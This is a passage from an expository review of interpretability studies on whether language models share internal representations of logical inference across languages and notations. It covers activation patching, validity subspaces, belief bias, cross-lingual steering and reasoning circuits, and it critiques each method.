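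Yuan and Su describe this evidence as correlational. To get causal evidence, they took the activation from one form of a concept, such as modus ponens in English, and patched it into another form, such as modus ponens in notation. They then counted how many of the model's ten most likely next tokens stayed the same.

| What they replaced | Likeliest tokens that stayed the same |
|---|---|
| The whole activation | 44–56% |
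| The ten directions along which activations vary most | 60–74% |
| The ten shared directions | 90–96% |
| Ten random directions | About 99% |

The paper concludes that the shared directions hold information that is interchangeable between forms. But replacing something the model does not use also leaves its output unchanged, which is presumably why random directions scored highest. Removing the shared directions did change the models' predictions, so the models do use them, but removing five directions associated with form had a much larger effect. Patching in a *different* concept would have been more informative, because the output should then change in a predictable way.

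The texts also limit what the experiment can show about inference. Each one already included its conclusion, so the models did not have to draw one. The English example of modus ponens is about rain and wet ground, but the Python version is a function named "modus_ponens" that returns q if p is true. A model could connect the two just because it has read textbooks that illustrate modus ponens with rain.

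Yuan and Su also found that replacing the whole activation worked much better between English and mathematical notation (65 to 73 per cent of tokens unchanged) than between English and code (16 to 22 per cent). They suggest that models represent statements differently from procedures. This does not explain why English and Chinese reached only 27 to 50 per cent, since both consist of statements here. The measure probably depends on which tokens usually come next in each form as well as on the reasoning, and Chinese text usually continues in Chinese.

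*The Geometry of Reasoning* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines activations at every step of arguments that share a logical structure but differ in topic and language. The activations themselves mostly reflected topic and language, but the way they changed from step to step was more alike when arguments had the same structure. This may be closer to what we would expect of a rule, which determines how to get from one statement to the next, but the evidence comes from observing the activations, not from intervening on them.

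### A subspace for conditional arguments

Kean and Boix-Adsera looked for the smallest part of an activation that a model needs to judge a conditional argument. Their 10,720 arguments, all in English, cover modus ponens, modus tollens, affirming the consequent and denying the antecedent. Some put the "if" clause second, as in "The cube is yellow if it is little", so a model can't rely on the order of the clauses.

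They tested Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-12B, without letting either model write a chain of thought. The method has four steps:

1. Choose a layer and a number of dimensions, such as two.
2. Keep the part of each activation that lies in a subspace of that size, and replace the rest with an average from unrelated text.
3. Adjust the subspace until the model's answers are as close as possible to its original ones.
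4. Test the result on new arguments, then do the reverse by removing only the subspace and keeping everything else.

When the researchers kept only two dimensions at layer 22 of Qwen and one at layer 21 of Gemma, both middle layers, the models still averaged 96 to 99 per cent on new arguments, including arguments with nonsense words and kinds of wording that had not been used to find the subspace. Their scores on factual questions, memory and multiplication fell to chance or below. When the researchers removed only these dimensions, accuracy on the arguments fell to about 50 per cent, while scores on the other tasks barely changed.

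The models had to answer "1" for valid and "2" for invalid, so the subspace might only have controlled which digit they wrote. It did so in one of Qwen's last layers, where removing it reduced the model's score to zero on factual questions with the options 1 and 2 but did no harm when the options were A and B. Removing the subspace at layer 22 affected neither version, so the subspace at that layer holds something more closely related to the argument.

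Kean and Boix-Adsera describe the subspace they found as "core machinery for logic", but it may mainly hold the result of the inference. A probe could read an argument's validity almost perfectly from Qwen's activations by layer 21, one layer before the subspace. If the model has already computed whether an argument is valid, later layers need only that result to answer correctly, and a single number can hold it. The number of dimensions needed also fell from layer to layer, as we would expect if the model gradually reduced the argument to that result. Some inference could still happen later, since the method keeps one or two numbers for every token and later layers can combine them. In Gemma, the activations in a two-dimensional version of the subspace also formed clusters for different argument forms, which would not be explained if the subspace held only validity.

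The subspace was not sufficient for longer deductions. Keeping only the subspace and removing it both affected performance on problems of up to three steps, such as "All blints are snicks. Hannah is a blint. Is Hannah a snick?" An early version of these problems contained a shortcut. Whenever the right answer was "no", the question used a category that the premises never mentioned, so a model could answer all 800 problems correctly by checking whether the word appeared in the premises. Qwen scored 99.8 per cent on that version and 73.6 per cent after the researchers corrected it.

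### Validity and plausibility point in similar directions

A shared subspace can also encode errors in reasoning. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) investigated why models tend to accept arguments with believable conclusions. They had ten models classify English syllogisms as valid or invalid, and separate statements as true or false.

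For each task, subtracting the average activation before one answer from the average activation before the other gave a direction, which points from "invalid" to "valid" in one task and from "false" to "true" in the other. In the two models examined most closely, the cosine similarity between these directions was 0.48 to 0.64. The validity direction was much less similar to directions from two unrelated tasks, with values between −0.17 and 0.13.

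Steering the models by adding the truth direction in certain late layers often changed a verdict from "invalid" to "valid", and adding the validity direction could change "false" to "true". Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, the content effect was larger where the two directions were more alike. A model whose representations of truth and validity partly overlap will make the same mistakes that psychologists found in people.

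Part of the similarity may come from the answers themselves. The researchers measured activations just before the model wrote its answer, and "valid" is closer in meaning to "true" than to "harmless", an answer from one of the unrelated tasks. The similarity also can't fully explain the content effect, because letting the models write a chain of thought greatly reduced the effect but left the two directions about as similar as before.

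Bertolazzi and colleagues also tried to separate validity from plausibility. They subtracted the average activation in the true-or-false task from the average in the validity task and added the difference to the model's activations while it judged syllogisms. Qwen2.5-32B had been 35 percentage points more accurate when validity and plausibility agreed than when they conflicted. The gap shrank to 7 points, but overall accuracy rose only from 81.6 to 82.2 per cent, so most of the errors remained. In Qwen3-14B, accuracy rose from 86.5 to 96.7 per cent, matching its accuracy with a chain of thought.

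They suggest that models confuse the concepts because most valid arguments in ordinary text have true premises, so models see few valid arguments for false conclusions. If so, we would expect models to learn the same shortcut in any language whose texts have this property, though this experiment used only English.

### Steering other languages with English syllogisms

Researchers can test whether languages share a representation by building a steering vector from one language and using it in another. In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Valentino, Kim and Dalal (2026) adapted the steering to each argument, which raised accuracy by up to 15 percentage points. Maraia and colleagues later built steering vectors from English syllogisms and tested them on translations into nine languages.

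Their most reliable method begins with the average activation for valid English syllogisms that the model judged correctly, and the same for invalid ones. When a new syllogism arrives, a probe trained on English guesses whether it is valid. The method then moves the syllogism's activation *a* towards the average *C* for the class that the probe chose:

new activation = *a* + α(*C* − *a*).

These are some of the results, as accuracy before and after steering:

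| Language | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 78.1 → 97.3% | 64.0 → 92.5% | 58.9 → 87.4% |
| German | 64.4 → 89.6% | 61.3 → 81.5% | 57.4 → 85.9% |
| Chinese | 66.4 → 88.8% | 58.9 → 74.2% | 54.9 → 81.6% |
| Bengali | 63.9 → 78.0% | 61.5 → 57.2% | 58.5 → 69.9% |
| Swahili | 62.9 → 67.8% | 56.2 → 63.1% | 52.5 → 65.6% |
| Telugu | 71.2 → 72.9% | 58.6 → 49.6% | 63.3 → 73.6% |

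The largest reported improvement was a relative gain of 36 per cent for Llama, whose average over all ten languages rose from 58.9 to 80.3 per cent, or 21 percentage points. Without English, the gain was 19 points. Results in German and Chinese improved greatly in all three models, but Mistral got worse in Bengali and Telugu, and EuroLLM-9B, a model built for European languages, got worse in French and Italian.

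The formula makes these gains weaker evidence about the models' reasoning. The researchers set α to 1, which reduces the formula to *C*, the average activation for the class that the probe predicted. The steered activation therefore depends on the argument only through the probe's prediction, and the model's answer in effect reproduces that prediction. When the probe was right, the steered versions of Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama were right every time in English and at least 96.9 per cent of the time in other languages.

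Although the probe had learned only from English, its average accuracy in the nine other languages was between 81 and 92 per cent in these four models, while the models' own answers were right only 58 to 67 per cent of the time. The models must represent something that correlates with validity in a similar way across languages, though they make poor use of it when answering. It need not be validity itself, because all the syllogisms came from the same 24 schemes. A probe could learn which combinations of "all", "some" and "no" usually go with a valid conclusion without learning anything that would help it with a new scheme.

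After steering, Qwen's accuracy was 88.7 per cent on reworded English syllogisms, in which, for example, "All celestial bodies are stars" became "Every single celestial body is a star". Its accuracy was 89.6 per cent in German and 88.8 per cent in Chinese. Rewording the English reduced this model's accuracy about as much as changing the language did.

### Abstractors

A different kind of steering tries to remove an argument's subject matter and keep its form. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Maraia, Valentino and colleagues, 2026) pairs English syllogisms with schematic versions, so that "All flowers need water" becomes "All X need Y". The researchers trained small networks, called Abstractors, to predict the schematic version's activation from that of the ordinary version. While the model processes a new syllogism, the method blends this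 prediction into several of the model's middle layers.

The results combine accuracy and belief bias in a single score, accuracy × (1 − bias). The bias is again the gap between problems where logic and plausibility agree and problems where they conflict. A model with 80 per cent accuracy and a gap of 25 points would score 60. These are averages over six models:

| Languages | Before | With Abstractors |
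|---|---|---|
| English | 58.1 | 97.0 |
| French, Spanish, Italian, German, Russian, Chinese | 47.8 | 85.6 |
| Bengali, Swahili, Telugu | 52.0 | 68.4 |

The three low-resource languages in the bottom row started with a higher score than French or Chinese, but this doesn't mean the models reasoned better in them, because a model that guesses at random has no belief bias and scores about 50. With Abstractors, Mistral-7B rose only from 47.6 to 53.0 in those languages, which is little better than guessing.

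In English, all six models did better on steered syllogisms than on schematic ones, by 4 to 17 per cent. They would be expected to do about equally well on both if the Abstractors only replaced words such as "flowers" and "water" with letters. The difference comes from training, which pulled each prediction towards the activation for a schematic argument with the same validity and pushed it away from the activation for one with the opposite validity. Training also used only schematic arguments that the model had judged correctly, substituting another when the model had got the matching one wrong. The Abstractors therefore learned to separate valid arguments from invalid ones as well as to remove subject matter, so they did some of the logical processing for the model.

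The researchers also trained separate Abstractors for valid and invalid arguments. When they used the correct answer to choose between the two, accuracy was close to 100 per cent in all the high-resource languages. They infer that the only remaining difficulty is distinguishing valid arguments from invalid ones, but that is the task they had set the models.

A probe trained on English to recognise validity did somewhat worse in other high-resource languages and much worse in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu. The researchers attribute the poor results to noisy activations, since the models were trained on little text in these three languages. But a probe worked well after training on a few examples in the target language. This suggests the activations did contain information about validity, at least partly along directions that differ from the English ones. Separate patterns for each language would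 also produce these results.

Steering had side effects in both experiments. One was higher perplexity, which means the model predicts ordinary text less well. Moving activations to a class average raised perplexity in other languages by only about 2 per cent in the four main models. Abstractors raised it by up to 5 per cent at the best settings and by more than 10 per cent at stronger ones. They also lowered scores on general exam questions, more in factual subjects than in algebra and formal logic. If abstractors had given the models a better general procedure for inference, formal logic scores should have risen, but they fell.

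Ordinary fine-tuning on English syllogisms transferred to other languages about as well as Abstractors did. In the three models tested with both methods, scores in high-resource languages were 78 to 93 after fine-tuning and 78 to 90 with Abstractors. Transfer therefore seems to depend more on what the models already share between languages than on the method used.

### Does shared machinery carry over to new problems?

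A circuit is a set of connected components that carry out a task. Geonhee Kim, Marco Valentino and André Freitas traced one in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024) for syllogisms such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are …". Some components suppress B, the term that appears in both premises, and others carry C forward to the answer. The circuit was necessary and sufficient for syllogisms written in symbols, and it worked for several forms of syllogism and in models of different designs and sizes. But when the syllogisms used ordinary words, what the models had learned about the world interfered with the circuit.

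Here shared machinery did predict success on other schemes. But a method that suppresses the repeated term could work identically in every language without being a rule of logic, because it could also produce fallacies. Given "All A are B. All C are B", it would suppress B and might conclude that all A are C, which is like inferring that roses are flowers because both need water.

To predict which problems a model will solve, researchers need to know what a mechanism computes and where it gets its inputs, not only that several tasks share it. Lin and colleagues' network, for example, apparently used the same shortcut for addition whether or not it gave the right answer. Wang, Yue and colleagues traced where each layer of their small transformers got its facts, which allowed them to explain why the models generalised better on one task than on another.

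Mechanisms shared between languages need not be universal. Yuan and Su cite a study by Javier Ferrando and Marta Costa-jussà in which Gemma 2B used very similar circuits in English and Spanish to make verbs agree with their subjects, a rule of grammar that Chinese lacks. They also cite work by Yuxin Chen and colleagues, who switched off neurons that were active in many languages and found that performance fell in all of them. This experiment goes further than Hu and colleagues' measurements of overlapping neurons because it shows that the models need those neurons. It doesn't show whether the neurons carry out inferences or do something more basic that every task requires.

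### Meaning, English or a rule of inference

The shared part of an activation could represent only what the sentences mean. A model has to map 下雨 and "rain" to the same meaning before it can reason about both in the same way, but it could do this and still use different patterns of inference in Chinese and English.

The shared part could also be closer to English than to a neutral representation. According to Yuan and Su, Yiran Zhao and colleagues found in 2024 that models' activations for other languages come to resemble those for English in the middle layers. If a model reasoned entirely through such activations, the mistakes it typically makes in English should appear in other languages too. But in ChLogic, Ministral-8B affirmed the consequent far more often in English than in Chinese.

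Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by patching activations between arguments that differ in both language and form. Suppose a model is given the premises "If it rained, the ground is wet. The ground is wet", from which nothing follows about rain. A researcher patches in the shared part of its activation for a Chinese modus ponens argument about an exam, then asks in English what follows from the premises. If that part represents the topic, the answer should mention the exam. If it represents only whether anything follows, the answer may be that something does, but the patch adds no information about what. If it represents the argument's form, the answer should be that the ground is wet, as it would be if the second premise were "It rained".

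Yuan and Su patched only between versions of the same concept, and Kean and Boix-Adsera tested only English. Both results are compatible with a shared logical form, but neither experiment could have produced this distinctive error.
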